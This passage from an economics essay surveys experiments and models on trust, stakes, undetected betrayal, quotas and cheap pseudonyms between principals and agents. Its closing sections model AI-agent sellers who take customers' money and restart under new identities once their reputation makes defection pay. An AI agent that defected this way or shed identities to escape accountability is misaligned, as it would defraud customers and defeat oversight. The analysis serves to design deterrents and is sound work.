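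At low trust, a selfish receiver does better by waiting to default if she expects medium trust next. Defaulting now and earning 15 in the next round is worth 42 + 0.5 × 15 = 49.5, while returning the sender's trust now and defaulting in the next round is worth 22 + 0.5 × 72 = 58. At medium trust, she defaults even if high trust would come next, because defaulting is worth 72 + 7.5 = 79.5 and waiting is worth 36 + 40 = 76. A sender who raises his trust one level at a time should therefore discover a selfish receiver at the medium level, before he has risked the most.

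The students knew that one receiver in eight was a computer that always returned the sender's trust. Among the human receivers in the basic version, 59 percent returned low trust in the first round, compared with 29 percent for medium trust and 24 percent for high trust. Many receivers wrote afterwards that they had imitated the computer at low trust, hoping the sender would trust them more. Their answers are direct evidence that people with hidden motives behave well while the stakes are low and wait for them to rise.

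Most senders opened with low trust, between 54 and 69 percent depending on the version of the experiment. Given how receivers behaved, a sender could expect to earn most by following the theory's cautious pattern and least by opening with high trust.

Kartal and colleagues then removed the low and medium levels for other groups, so senders could choose only high trust or none. A sender who never trusts anyone expects to earn 96 over the whole relationship. If he offers high trust, he can expect 224 from an honest receiver and 72 from one who defaults at once. High trust is therefore worth offering if at least 15.8 percent of receivers are honest. The computer already accounts for 12.5 percent, so only about 4 percent of the human receivers need to be honest. Three other versions of the experiment raised this requirement. The last two columns below give the share of possible joint gains from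 cooperation that the pairs achieved.

| Version | Human receivers who must be honest for high trust to pay | Graded trust | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.8% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger losses from default | 15.0% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gains from honesty | 23.8% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gains, and three computers that always default | 41.7% | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically clear. In the basic version, most senders chose high trust when the only alternative was none. Those who could test the receiver first usually did, and both sides lost some of the gains from high trust during the test. In the last version, most senders refused to offer high trust, and the lower levels allowed some cooperation.

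The lower levels of trust clearly raised the senders' own earnings only in the last version, although starting small is supposed to protect the principal. Even there, senders only roughly broke even with graded trust. With all-or-nothing trust, they lost an amount equal to about 13 percent of what they would have earned from full cooperation.

The receivers also tended to reciprocate high trust more often when it was the only level available. One possible reason is that a test signals distrust, which makes people who were otherwise willing to be honest less inclined to be so. Dickens and colleagues feared that demanding a bond would have the same effect. Another possible reason is that the choice of levels made receivers think harder about their own advantage. In either case, a principal who judges agents by their conduct under a cautious schedule may underestimate how many are honest.

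Microcredit lenders commonly start with very small loans and increase them after each repayment. Kartal and colleagues knew of no field study showing that such steep schedules are best. They suggest that lenders who care about borrowers' welfare should vary the schedule and compare the results, because the first loans may be too small to help anyone.

### Coordination without a gain from betrayal

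*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found the largest benefit from raising stakes gradually, but in a game where no one could gain by exploiting the others. It put 256 people in Beijing into groups of four. In each period, every member received 20 points and could contribute either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, the contributors lost their stakes. With a stake of 14, a member whose partners all contributed would finish with 34 points if she contributed too and 20 if she held back. She had a reason to hold back only if she feared that someone else would.

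Some groups faced a stake of 14 in all twelve periods. Others faced a stake of 2 for six periods and then 14 for the other six. In the gradual version, the stake rose by 2 each period from 2 to 12 and then stayed at 14. (In two of the 18 sessions the highest stake was 12.) By the last period, all four members contributed in 11 of the 18 gradual groups (61 percent), 6 of the 18 groups with the jump (33 percent) and 3 of the 18 groups that had started high (17 percent).

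A member gains by contributing only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that the other three will all contribute. If they decide independently, each must be about 79 percent likely to contribute for that chance to be even. Small doubts about individuals can therefore stop a whole group. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of people who contributed fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40 points.

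Each small success gave members of the gradual groups a reason to expect another, and they briefly expected the same of strangers. When Ye and colleagues reshuffled everyone into new groups, 86 percent of the people from the gradual groups contributed in the first period, compared with 74 percent of the rest. The difference disappeared in the next period, after people had seen how their new groups performed.

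The gradual stakes rose by 100 percent at first and by about 17 percent at the end, while the growth limit in the earlier examples allowed only a few percent a period. The faster growth did no harm because nobody could gain by waiting for a larger stake. The participants also did not know the later stakes, so they could not have planned for them.

Ye and colleagues note that cooperation was low in the high-stakes stage of the 2006 prisoner's dilemma experiment, where players could gain by defecting. They suggest that their own groups did better because nobody could profit by exploiting the contributions of others. Their results are therefore good evidence that small successes build confidence among people who want the same outcome, but not that such successes make people trustworthy when they could gain by defecting.

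### Borrowers who can keep the money

Brown and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting*, tested how well the threat of a cutoff works by varying what a borrower could do after a default. Bulow and Rogoff had raised this issue about countries that can save. In the experiment, 186 students in Tilburg and San Diego played as lenders and borrowers in seven-period relationships. The lender could offer up to 10 points and name the repayment. The borrower's investment tripled the loan, and then she repaid or defaulted.

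Suppose the lender offers 10 each time and asks for 20 back, splitting the profit equally. An honest borrower keeps 10 per period. In the version with strong exclusion, a defaulter had to spend everything at once and could not invest again without a new loan. Defaulting in the first period would gain her 20 but cost her at least 60 in later profits, so even a selfish borrower should repay.

With weak exclusion, a borrower who defaulted on a loan of 10 kept the money and invested it again in every later period. She would make 20 a period on her own, twice as much as an honest customer, so the continuation value of the relationship was negative. The lender could still give her a reason to repay by starting small. If he always asked for twice the loan and never lent to a defaulter again, she would repay loans of 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 to get a last loan of 10, which she would keep.

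Weak exclusion greatly reduced lasting cooperation. In 48 percent of the 144 relationships with strong exclusion, a loan was offered, accepted and repaid in each of the first five periods, compared with 12 percent of the 135 relationships with weak exclusion. Borrowers defaulted on 16 percent of the first loans they accepted under strong exclusion and on 35 percent under weak exclusion. The average loan was 6.9 under strong exclusion and 5.0 under weak exclusion. Lenders earned 13.0 points a period under strong exclusion and 10.7 under weak exclusion, hardly more than the 10 they would have had without lending.

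The evidence on rising loans is less clear. Lenders offered smaller first loans when exclusion was weak, but borrowers were also more likely to reject small loans then. Brown and Serra-Garcia suggest that some honest borrowers wanted the lender to test them with a larger loan. In relationships that lasted at least five periods, the average loan rose from 5.8 to 7.6 under weak exclusion and from 6.5 to 8.6 under strong exclusion, where the lender had no need to start small. Loans that grow over time therefore do not prove that a lender is limiting the borrower's temptation to default.

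Lenders also punished default less firmly than the theory assumes. They offered the same borrower another loan in the next period about 61 percent of the time after a default, compared with about 97 percent after a repayment. MacLeod described this problem, noting that an agent who expects forgiveness has less to lose. Even so, borrowers under strong exclusion repaid most of their loans until the last period, when many more defaulted.

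Exclusion is often a weak threat outside the laboratory too. Brown and Serra-Garcia cite World Bank data in which 109 of 198 countries took more than two years to enforce a secured debt after a bankruptcy. They also quote a press report on Indian company owners who start a new firm in a relative's name during bankruptcy proceedings and move the business into it. They mention one estimate that 60 to 90 percent of a wealth manager's clients follow her when she changes firms. The threat of dismissal may therefore do little to keep her honest, because she would take most of her clients with her.

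A lender can also strengthen the threat of refusing future loans. In a study in Malawi published in 2012, Xavier Giné, Jessica Goldberg and Dean Yang worked with a lender that fingerprinted some of the farmers who applied for loans. Without fingerprinting, a farmer who defaulted could hope to borrow again under another name. Fingerprinting improved repayment among the farmers who had seemed most likely to default and made little difference to the others. This fits the theory, since a stronger threat should affect only people who would otherwise have defaulted.

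### Temptation in the coffee and rose trades

In export trade, a seller who has agreed to deliver later at a fixed price can gain by breaking the contract and selling elsewhere if the market price rises. Arthur Blouin and Rocco Macchiavello's 2019 study of coffee sellers compared these contracts with ones whose price followed the market, which removed that gain. When the market price rose unexpectedly, defaults increased only on the fixed-price contracts. To rule out sellers who were unable to produce the coffee, Blouin and Macchiavello also looked at price rises that came after production was complete.

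Unlike the coffee study, which concerns sellers who gave in to temptation, *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses sellers who resisted it to measure what their relationships were worth. It draws on records of every shipment of roses from Kenya over four years. Growers could sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices change constantly, or directly to foreign buyers at prices that usually stayed fixed all season. Courts played almost no part in the direct trade, because roses perish quickly and nobody could later establish their condition on arrival. Of 74 growers who answered a survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and few of those contracts specified volumes or quality.

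Suppose a grower has promised a buyer 10,000 roses at 20 cents each, and the auction price rises to 30 cents. She could earn an extra 1,000 euros by selling them at auction instead. If she delivers them to the buyer anyway, keeping his business must be worth at least 1,000 euros to her. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2010) use this reasoning in an early draft. The method gives only a minimum value for the relationship, because she might also have turned down a larger gain.

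Macchiavello and Morjaria found evidence that the value of a relationship limited how many roses buyers and sellers traded, as a cap on stakes would. They also found that relationships became more valuable with age, which they attribute to buyers' growing confidence in the seller. Ray's theory of late rewards could also explain why the relationship became more valuable to the seller. Under that theory, she would have more to look forward to as the relationship aged, even if the buyer had known her motives from the start.

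Violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 provided a sharper test. It spread through some of the country's flower-growing regions but not others. Of the 74 growers in the survey, 42 were in the affected regions. On average, half of their workers were missing, and they replaced only about 5 percent of the missing workers. These growers could not fill all their orders and had to choose which buyers to serve.

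The growers delivered most reliably to buyers they had known for a moderate length of time. If they had considered only the value of each relationship, they would have favoured their oldest buyers. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain the pattern by how much a delivery could still change a buyer's opinion of the grower. A new relationship was not yet worth much effort. A buyer she had known for a moderate time was still forming an opinion, so she gained a lot by delivering in a crisis. An old buyer was already convinced that she was reliable and would not change his mind over one order missed during a crisis, so she had less to lose by failing to deliver.

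In an earlier working paper of the same title, Macchiavello and Morjaria reported that relationships were more likely to survive if the grower delivered reliably during the violence. Buyers may have rewarded reliability, but growers may also have tried harder for buyers they already expected to keep.

Buyers in international trade often start small. Rauch and Watson cite a 1992 survey in which American firms said they often began with small orders from suppliers in poorer countries and increased them gradually. The firms mainly wanted to learn whether a supplier's managers and workers could meet their requirements. They also preferred to stay with suppliers they knew, and commonly took on new ones only when the existing ones could not meet their needs. The survey therefore provides little evidence on whether starting small protects buyers from suppliers who could do the work but choose to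 cheat.

### Defections that soon come to light

These studies support the no-defection condition better than they support raising stakes in steps. More coffee sellers broke their contracts when they had more to gain by it, more student borrowers defaulted when they had less to lose, and more risky borrowers repaid when fingerprinting gave them more to lose. Small starts helped people who were unsure of one another begin cooperating. But when the agent was tempted to defect, small starts clearly raised joint earnings in only one of the four comparisons by Kartal and colleagues, the one in which many receivers were certain to default. None of the experiments used a schedule slow enough to test the growth limit, and none offered a stake large enough to change a participant's life. Kartal and colleagues paid their students about 33 euros on average.

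In nearly all of these studies, the principal also found out about a defection almost at once. The students saw their partner's choice before the next decision, buyers knew when roses or coffee had not arrived, and lenders knew when a payment was late. In the general no-defection condition, this means that p was close to 1 and T was short. None of the researchers varied p or T.

The Beijing experiment came closest to hiding a defection. Members learned at the end of each period whether anyone had held back, but not who or how many, and groups that failed once rarely recovered. By contrast, a client who receives bad advice on a question he can't check may never learn that anything went wrong. He would keep paying the adviser, and might trust her with higher-stakes decisions, because her record would not show a betrayal.

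## Judgments that are rarely or never checked

If a client may never discover that his adviser has betrayed him, she has less to lose by doing it. She also keeps her usual income until he finds out, so she risks only her bond (B) and what the relationship is worth to her from then on (V), and the longer he takes, the less these are worth to her today. If he finds out with probability p, after T periods, the general no-defection condition is

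gS ≤ pδ<sup>T</sup>(V + B).

In the basic example, the adviser nets 10 a period, δ is 0.9, g is 1 and V is 100. If she has posted no bond and the client always discovers a betrayal one period later, the stake cap is 90. The cap falls to 18 if he discovers only one betrayal in five, and to about 7 if those discoveries also take ten periods instead of one.

The probability p is the chance that a betrayal is both discovered and punished. A client who discovers half of all betrayals and forgives three-fifths of those he discovers has a p of 0.2. The p that matters is the one for the decision on which the adviser would betray him, and it may be far below the average. Suppose he checks a fifth of her judgments. If she cannot predict which ones, p is 0.2 for all of them. If he always checks her tax advice and never checks her valuations, the cap is 90 for tax advice and zero for valuations, and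 a spotless record on tax is little evidence of how reliable her valuations are. He does better to choose at random which judgments to check, after she has given them.

As p approaches zero, so does the cap. If the client discovers only one betrayal in a hundred, he would have to make the relationship worth about 6,700 to the adviser, or 670 a period, to secure a stake of 60. If p is zero, no premium or bond is large enough, so a relationship cannot secure a judgment that nobody can ever check. However, p may be above zero even if the client can't tell good advice from bad, because he may hear about the bribe from the person who paid it. He has no such source if the adviser slants her answers to suit her own preferences.

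Raising the stakes gradually doesn't solve the problem. In Hua and Watson's model, the relationship ends as soon as the agent betrays, so the principal learns something from each period of cooperation. When a bad agent would gain 20 from betrayal at full stakes, raising the stakes from a tenth of their full level took 43 periods. If the client catches one slanted judgment in a hundred, an adviser who makes one judgment per period and slants all 43 still has a 65 percent chance of reaching full stakes without being caught.

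### Many small slants

The client might try to protect himself by splitting one large judgment into many small ones. Suppose he asks for k judgments at once, each with stake S, and would discover each slanted one independently with probability p. The chance that he discovers at least one of k slanted judgments is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Without a bond, the adviser is honest about all of them if

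kgS ≤ [1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>]δ<sup>T</sup>V.

With p at 0.2 and discovery after one period, the limits for the basic adviser are as follows:

| Judgments (k) | Chance of discovering at least one slant | Largest safe total stake | Largest safe stake for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 36% | 32 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 67% | 61 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 89% | 80 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 99% | 89 | 4.4 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 90 | 1.8 |

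A client who looked at each decision separately would allow a stake of 18 on each of his ten questions. The adviser would then gain 180 by slanting every answer and expect to lose only 80. She can lose the relationship only once, so each further slant adds less to her expected loss than the one before. The first raises her chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, and the tenth raises it by less than three. With equal stakes, she therefore does best to slant either all her answers or none, so the client needs to test only whether she would gain by slanting all of them.

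The limit therefore has to apply to the client's open exposure, the sum of all stakes on which the adviser could already have defected without yet being discovered. In the example, the client's open exposure cannot safely exceed 90, however finely he splits his questions.

Slow discovery adds to open exposure even if the client asks only one question per period. Suppose he discovers every slanted answer, but ten periods late. For a single slant, the cap would be about 35. But an adviser who starts slanting can do so ten times before he dismisses her. Those ten gains are worth 6.5 times the stake to her today, so the cap on each question is only about 5.4. A judgment stops counting toward open exposure when its result comes in. If some judgments never produce a result, the amount the client may already have lost keeps growing.

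Splitting the work helps only if the client's chances of discovering each slanted answer are independent. If the slanted answers all depend on the same false assumption, the client will probably notice all of them or none. His chance of discovery then stays at 0.2 however many questions he asks, and the safe total stays at 18.

### Telling bad luck from betrayal

A client who sees how a decision turned out may still not know whether the advice was honest. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model of friends and enemies to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Honest advisers are then sometimes wrong, so a wrong forecast no longer proves that the adviser lied. Benabou and Laroque found that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain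 that she is dishonest.

Suppose an honest adviser's forecasts are right 80 percent of the time. A dishonest adviser has equally good information but reverses her forecast one time in four, when that benefits her, so she is right 65 percent of the time. She is 1.75 times as likely as an honest adviser to be wrong, so a wrong forecast should make the client more suspicious. But three correct forecasts in a row are enough to make him less suspicious than he was before the wrong one. If he starts with odds of ten to one that she is honest, it typically takes about 38 forecasts to bring them down to even. She can delay this further by telling the truth whenever he seems to doubt her.

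The client has to decide how severely to treat bad results. Suppose honest advice turns out badly one time in five and slanted advice three times in five. If he dismisses the adviser after any bad result, an honest one lasts five periods on average, and the relationship is worth only about 36 to her. Slanting an answer raises her chance of dismissal from 20% to 60%. The relevant p is the increase of 0.4, because she would have faced the other 0.2 anyway. The stake cap is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 × 36, or about 13.

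If he dismisses her after half of bad results, chosen at random, an honest adviser lasts ten periods on average and the relationship is worth about 53 to her. But a slanted answer adds only 20 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, so the cap falls to about 9.5. If he dismisses her after a quarter of bad results, an honest adviser lasts twenty periods on average and the cap is about 6. A client who finds it hard to replace a good adviser may still prefer a gentler rule, as long as he also entrusts her with less.

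Some principals go on trusting an agent they know has cheated. In Pei (2020), *Trust and Betrayals*, a long-lived seller deals with a series of buyers who each buy once and can see all her past actions. Every type of seller gains by cheating a buyer who trusts her, and the types differ only in how much honest effort costs them. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from an honest sale and loses 3 from a dishonest one, so he is willing to buy if he thinks the chance of honesty is at least 75 percent. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, every type except those with the highest and lowest costs is honest about three-quarters of the time in the long run, using up her reputation and then rebuilding it. At that rate, buyers do no better on average than if they had bought nothing, so only the seller benefits from their tolerance.

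### Good advisers who have to prove themselves

Strictness can also change how honest advisers behave. In Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, an expert is either good or bad and wants only to keep her job. A good expert sometimes has a sound idea, which always succeeds, and sometimes a long shot, which usually fails. A bad expert has only ideas that fail. The principal can see whether a project succeeded, but not how promising the idea was.

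Suppose a good expert has a 20 percent chance of a sound idea in each period and a 40 percent chance of a long shot, which succeeds one time in ten. A success gains the principal 1, a failure loses him 2, employing the expert costs him 0.05 a period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If he already knows that she is good, she doesn't need to prove it and can wait for sound ideas. She is then worth (0.2 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 to him.

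Now suppose he is only 99 percent sure that she is good. If he gives her one period to prove herself, she will try a long shot when she has nothing better, because only a success will save her job. A good expert has a 24 percent chance of a success. Each success is worth 1 immediately and another 1.35 in future profits, because it proves that she is good. His expected gain from successes is about 0.56, but failed long shots cost him 0.72 on average, so he would rather not hire her.

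Giving the expert more chances doesn't help. If the principal will eventually dismiss an expert who never succeeds, she must have a last chance, and even a good expert will gamble on it. He would lose by employing her for that period, so he would dismiss her before it, and the previous period would become the last. Deb and colleagues prove that a patient principal cannot escape this by letting his confidence decline ever more slowly. With these numbers, the slightest doubt reduces the value of hiring the expert from 1.5 to zero.

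Bonuses don't help either, since a reward for success only makes a long shot more attractive. The principal could promise to pay the expert for an honest failure, but once he has decided to let her go, he has no reason to keep the promise. It would help if she had to compensate him for failures, which would work like a bond.

A more surprising remedy is a fixed term. If the principal keeps the expert for twenty periods and then lets her go, regardless of her results, she has no reason to gamble. In the example, this arrangement is worth about 1.3 to him. Deb and colleagues use this result to defend term limits for politicians, even though voters then lose some who have proved to be good. In an earlier version, *Our distrust is very expensive* (2019), Deb, Mitchell and Pai recommend longer contracts for experts and subscriptions for online news, so that a publisher does not have to win each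 click separately.

The proof assumes that the principal never ends the relationship for good when the expert first proves herself. The fixed term breaks that assumption, because an expert who first succeeds in the last period has to leave anyway. The fixed term also works only because this expert gains nothing from a bad project except a chance to keep her job. A corruptible adviser would take a bribe in the last period of a fixed term, when she has no future with the client to lose. So a client who doesn't know whether his adviser is insecure or corruptible can't tell whether a fixed term would make her advice better or worse.

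### When the adviser distrusts the client

An adviser may also hold back the truth because she doesn't know what the client will do with it. In Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), *Starting small to communicate*, the adviser learns in each period whether the right answer is 0 or 1, each equally likely. She reports it to the client, who then chooses a number. She wants him to choose the right answer, but he may secretly prefer a number that is higher by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the number he chooses and the one that side wants.

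Suppose b is 1 and the right answer is 1. If she says 1, a biased client will choose 2. If she falsely says 0, a biased client will choose 1, as she wants, but an unbiased client will choose 0. In a single period, she therefore tells the truth only if she thinks the chance that he is biased is at most 1/(2b), or one half here.

If she thinks the chance is 60 percent, she can still be honest if the two meet twice and she puts most of the stakes in the second meeting. By following his bias in the first meeting, a biased client gains b<sup>2</sup> on that meeting's share of the stakes. But he exposes himself and loses her advice in the second, which is worth 1/4 on the remaining share. The two balance when the share left for the second meeting is

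4b<sup>2</sup>/(1 + 4b<sup>2</sup>),

or 80 percent if b is 1. A biased client then follows his bias in the first meeting one time in three. If he behaves well, her estimate that he is biased falls to exactly one half, so she tells the truth again. If b were 2, she would leave 94 percent of the stakes for the second meeting.

Unlike the principal in Hua and Watson, this adviser does not want to identify a bad partner early. She would rather give useful advice to a biased client than give none, and she can no longer give it credibly once he has revealed his bias. With more meetings, both sides prefer to spread the stakes over all of them. If the possible bias is large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise quickly near the end.

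In this model, both sides learn after every meeting what the right answer was and what the client chose. If the adviser never found out what the client did with her advice, the client would have no reason to behave well in the first meeting, however small its stakes. The result therefore supports starting with low-stakes advice only where feedback is quick.

### Rationing answers instead of checking them

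A principal who can't check individual judgments may still know how often each answer should come up. The principal can then set a quota, which limits the agent's answers taken together. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) gives two examples. Regulators in the United States look for doctors who prescribe opioids to an unusually large share of their patients, and some universities fix the share of students who can get each grade, which they can enforce without rereading any exams.

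The general method comes from *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005). Suppose two colleagues often vote on what to do, and each cares a lot about some votes and little about others. Both would like the one who cares more to win when they disagree, but on any single vote, each would claim to care a lot. If each can make that claim on only half of the votes, each does best to save it for the votes that matter most to her. The rule makes her compare her own votes, so nobody else has to know how much she cares.

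The same method can constrain a doctor's prescribing. Suppose she has 100 patients and 30 percent of such patients need a strong painkiller. She gets a benefit of 5 from prescribing it to someone who needs it and 2 from prescribing it to someone who doesn't, because that patient will be grateful too. With no limit, she prescribes it to everyone. If the regulator requires exactly 30 prescriptions and 30 patients need the drug, she does best to give it to those 30, since moving a prescription to anyone else would reduce her benefit by 3. The regulator gets the right result even if p is zero for every patient.

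The number of patients who need the drug will rarely be exactly 30. If it is 36, six of them go without, and if it is 24, six people get a drug they don't need. If patients' needs are independent, the average error is about 3.7 prescriptions per 100 patients. With 10,000 patients and a quota of 3,000, it is about 37 prescriptions, or 0.4 percent of patients. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of answers on which a quota forces the agent to lie shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later had to loosen a bound in the original paper's definition of near-truthful answers, but the main theorem still holds.

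Ball and Kattwinkel calculated that under a quota, a doctor who has 200 patients and chooses among three drugs will give the wrong one to no more than 10 percent of them on average. Having more patients reduces this error, which comes from chance, but does not reduce the error caused by a wrong quota. If the regulator underestimates the need for one of the three drugs by one percentage point, up to 2 percent of patients may get the wrong drug. The errors can exceed the shortfall because one wrong prescription can cause another. A doctor who runs out of the strong drug may give a patient the medium one instead, and then have to give the weak one to someone who needed the medium.

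### What a quota requires

The regulator has to learn the 30 percent figure from someone other than the doctor, who would exaggerate it to get a larger quota. He might pay specialists to examine a small sample of patients thoroughly. A quota can therefore replace checks on most judgments, but someone must still be able to check a few to work out how large the quota should be.

The principal needs to know much less about the agent's motives. Ball and Kattwinkel describe a 2014 result by Alexander Frankel for a principal who knows how often each kind of case occurs but not what the agent wants. As long as both prefer higher actions in cases that call for them, quotas of this kind protect the principal best against the worst preferences the agent might have.

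Without that shared preference, a quota can fail completely. Suppose a drug company pays the doctor 4 for each prescription to a patient who doesn't need its drug. Such a prescription is now worth 6 to her, and a proper one only 5. She gives all 30 to the wrong patients, and her total still matches the quota. A quota works only if the agent cannot gain by reshuffling her answers among the cases. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if she can, no other way of linking the decisions will reliably produce the answers the principal wants, however many decisions he links and even if he can use payments. A quota therefore controls a general bias towards one answer, but not the effect of a bribe tied to particular cases.

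The cases also have to be of similar importance. A loan officer who can approve 30 applications out of 100 may approve the largest loans if she gains most from those. To limit his losses, the principal has to cap the total amount she lends as well as the number of loans.

### Budgets spent over time

Most agents make decisions one at a time. Jackson and Sonnenschein let the agent use her quota as she goes, and she cannot give an answer again once its quota runs out. This works well if she is patient enough. The doctor would get 2 today by prescribing the strong drug to someone who doesn't need it. If she saved the prescription for a patient who needs it nine periods later, she would get 5, but with δ at 0.9 per period that is worth only 1.9 to her today, so she would rather prescribe it now.

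Frankel (2016), in *Discounted quotas*, studied a quota that allows for this impatience. The quota fixes the expected number of times the agent chooses each action, but discounts later choices at the same rate as she discounts the future. A prescription the doctor saves for nine periods then becomes about 2.6 prescriptions, so impatience no longer gives her a reason to waste it. Frankel describes a setting in which the principal can do no better than offer the agent a choice among such quotas. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, a 2018 study by Yingni Guo and Johannes Hörner found that a discounted quota is not the best arrangement if needs persist from one period to the next. During an epidemic, for instance, a doctor could use up a year's quota in a month on patients who all needed the drug.

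Under a discounted quota, an agent earns future authority by holding back and loses it by acting, so the principal can use authority to reward her when he cannot pay her. Deb and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell on similar relationships, in which there are no payments and the agent has new private information in every period.

Rewarding an agent with future authority has a drawback for the principal, who has to let the agent use it. Suppose an official gains 3 from every project she approves, good or bad. She will turn down a bad project today only if she expects in return later approvals worth at least 3 to her now. After a long run of bad projects, she may have saved more approvals than there are good projects to use them on, and the principal then has to accept some bad ones. If he cancels her unused approvals at the end of the year, she will approve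 bad projects in December to avoid losing them.

Rationing works only when a client has many similar decisions to compare, so it can't help one with a single large question. If nobody can ever check the answer, he has to risk no more than he could bear to lose, choose an adviser who gains nothing from a wrong answer, or rely on her integrity.

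## New identities, new versions and many copies

Even a client who checks every answer has no leverage over an adviser who can drop her name and come back under another. If a new name is worth as much as the old one, V is zero, so the stake cap is zero too.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They quote a report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her too, and then to another, where she said she was dying of AIDS.

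In their model, players meet a random partner in each period. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Some players leave after each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what the holder of any name has done. If names are permanent, players can keep each other honest by cooperating with everyone except those who have just defected without cause. If players can freely change names, a defector can return as a newcomer and escape punishment.

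The group could instead agree that everyone will defect forever after a single defection. In theory this keeps everyone cooperating, but one malicious player or one mistake would end all cooperation. A sturdier convention is to let veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to put up with it. Starting again under a new name then puts a player at a disadvantage.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each period and defecting gains a player 1. In a period when veterans collect dues, a newcomer gets 1.9 less on average than a veteran. A defector has a 90 percent chance of still being there in the next period, so veterans have to collect dues about 58 percent of the time to offset the gain from defecting (0.9 × 0.58 × 1.9 ≈ 1). In seminar slides on the paper, van Deursen gives the average payoff as 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. It is about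 0.95 in this example and 0.86 if a quarter leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers bear the loss, as the cautious new partners do in Ghosh and Ray's model.

An entry fee would let the group trust newcomers at once, but a fee large enough to deter the rich would keep out the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that its holder cannot replace. An issuer gives each person exactly one per community, without revealing who holds it. Anyone who then uses an ordinary, replaceable name arouses suspicion. But the issuer must be able to tell people apart, and a company can create any number of AI agents, so the permanent name would have to belong to the company.

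People can also keep their names but hide part of their record. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studied players who choose which signals of their past conduct to disclose, and found that cooperation breaks down if the players live long enough.

### When a better reputation increases the temptation

Dues make a good reputation valuable, but it also attracts customers its holder could steal from. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this for markets where AI agents sell services and whoever controls them can abandon one identity for another.

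A seller's reputation in their model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The level is her average rating, and the maturity is the amount of recent evidence behind it. Together they determine her volume, the value customers entrust to her in each period. In the numerical examples, volume is the square root of level times maturity. A seller with a level of 0.9 has a volume of 0.3 if her maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 if her maturity is also 0.9.

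In each period, she can serve her customers honestly or take their money. If she is honest, she earns a fee on her volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves her later ratings. If she defects, she keeps a large share of the volume and pays to restart with almost no reputation.

In the baseline version, the fee is 6 percent of volume and a defector can keep 70 percent. On a scale where the best possible reputation brings a volume of 100, restarting costs 5 and a new identity has a volume of 1. Suppose δ is 0.9 and reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed.

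| Volume | Value of staying honest | Value of defecting and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| 70 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 65.5 |

The seller is honest until her volume reaches about 45, and then she takes the money. Each extra unit of volume adds 0.6 to the value of honesty, because it brings a fee of 0.06 in every period, but it adds 0.7 to the value of defecting. If restarting were free, sellers would defect at every volume, and if it cost about 10.5, even the largest would be honest.

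With no bond, a seller's temptation to defect rises with her reputation when the share she could keep by defecting is larger than f/(1 − δ), where f is the fee per unit. The adviser on commission defected at every constant stake under the same condition. If δ is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the fees on each unit of volume are worth 1.2, well above the 0.7 she could keep by defecting, so a better reputation makes her more reliable. A customer who sees only her rating can't tell whether a better reputation makes her more or less likely to defect.

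The formula is exact only for reputations that never change. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. The formula was almost exact when each period's results made up 0.1 percent of a seller's reputation, and it became less accurate as that share rose to 20 percent. At the larger shares, temptation rose with reputation in some ranges and fell in others.

They also compared sellers who have to start again after defecting with sellers who keep their old names. A marketplace that just averages ratings penalizes the second group only lightly. If the latest result counts for 10 percent, a defector's level falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and she keeps her maturity. Defection was generally profitable over a wider range of reputations when sellers could keep their names. A defector may therefore lose even less by keeping her old name than by switching to an easily obtained new one.

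### What a bond adds and what it costs

Gatta and colleagues then let the market require a bond in proportion to volume, which blockchain users call staking. Suppose the bond is 10 percent of volume and tying up the money costs the seller 3 percent of the bond per period. At a volume of 100, her net fee falls from 6 to 5.7, so honesty is worth 57. Defecting, which now forfeits the bond of 10, is worth about 55.5. She is honest at this volume and every smaller one.

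The cost of holding a bond weakens its deterrent effect. An extra unit of bond reduces the gain from defecting by 1, once, but an honest seller bears the cost of holding it in every period. If that cost is 7.5 percent and δ is 0.95, it adds up to 1.5, so a larger bond makes defection relatively more attractive to a high-volume seller. Gatta and colleagues show that this creates no new defectors as long as the fee rate exceeds the cost of holding a unit of bond, because fees that high already make honesty worthwhile for high-volume sellers. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the holding cost exceeds the fee rate. The market can avoid much of the problem by paying interest on the bond, as Becker and Stigler's official received on hers.

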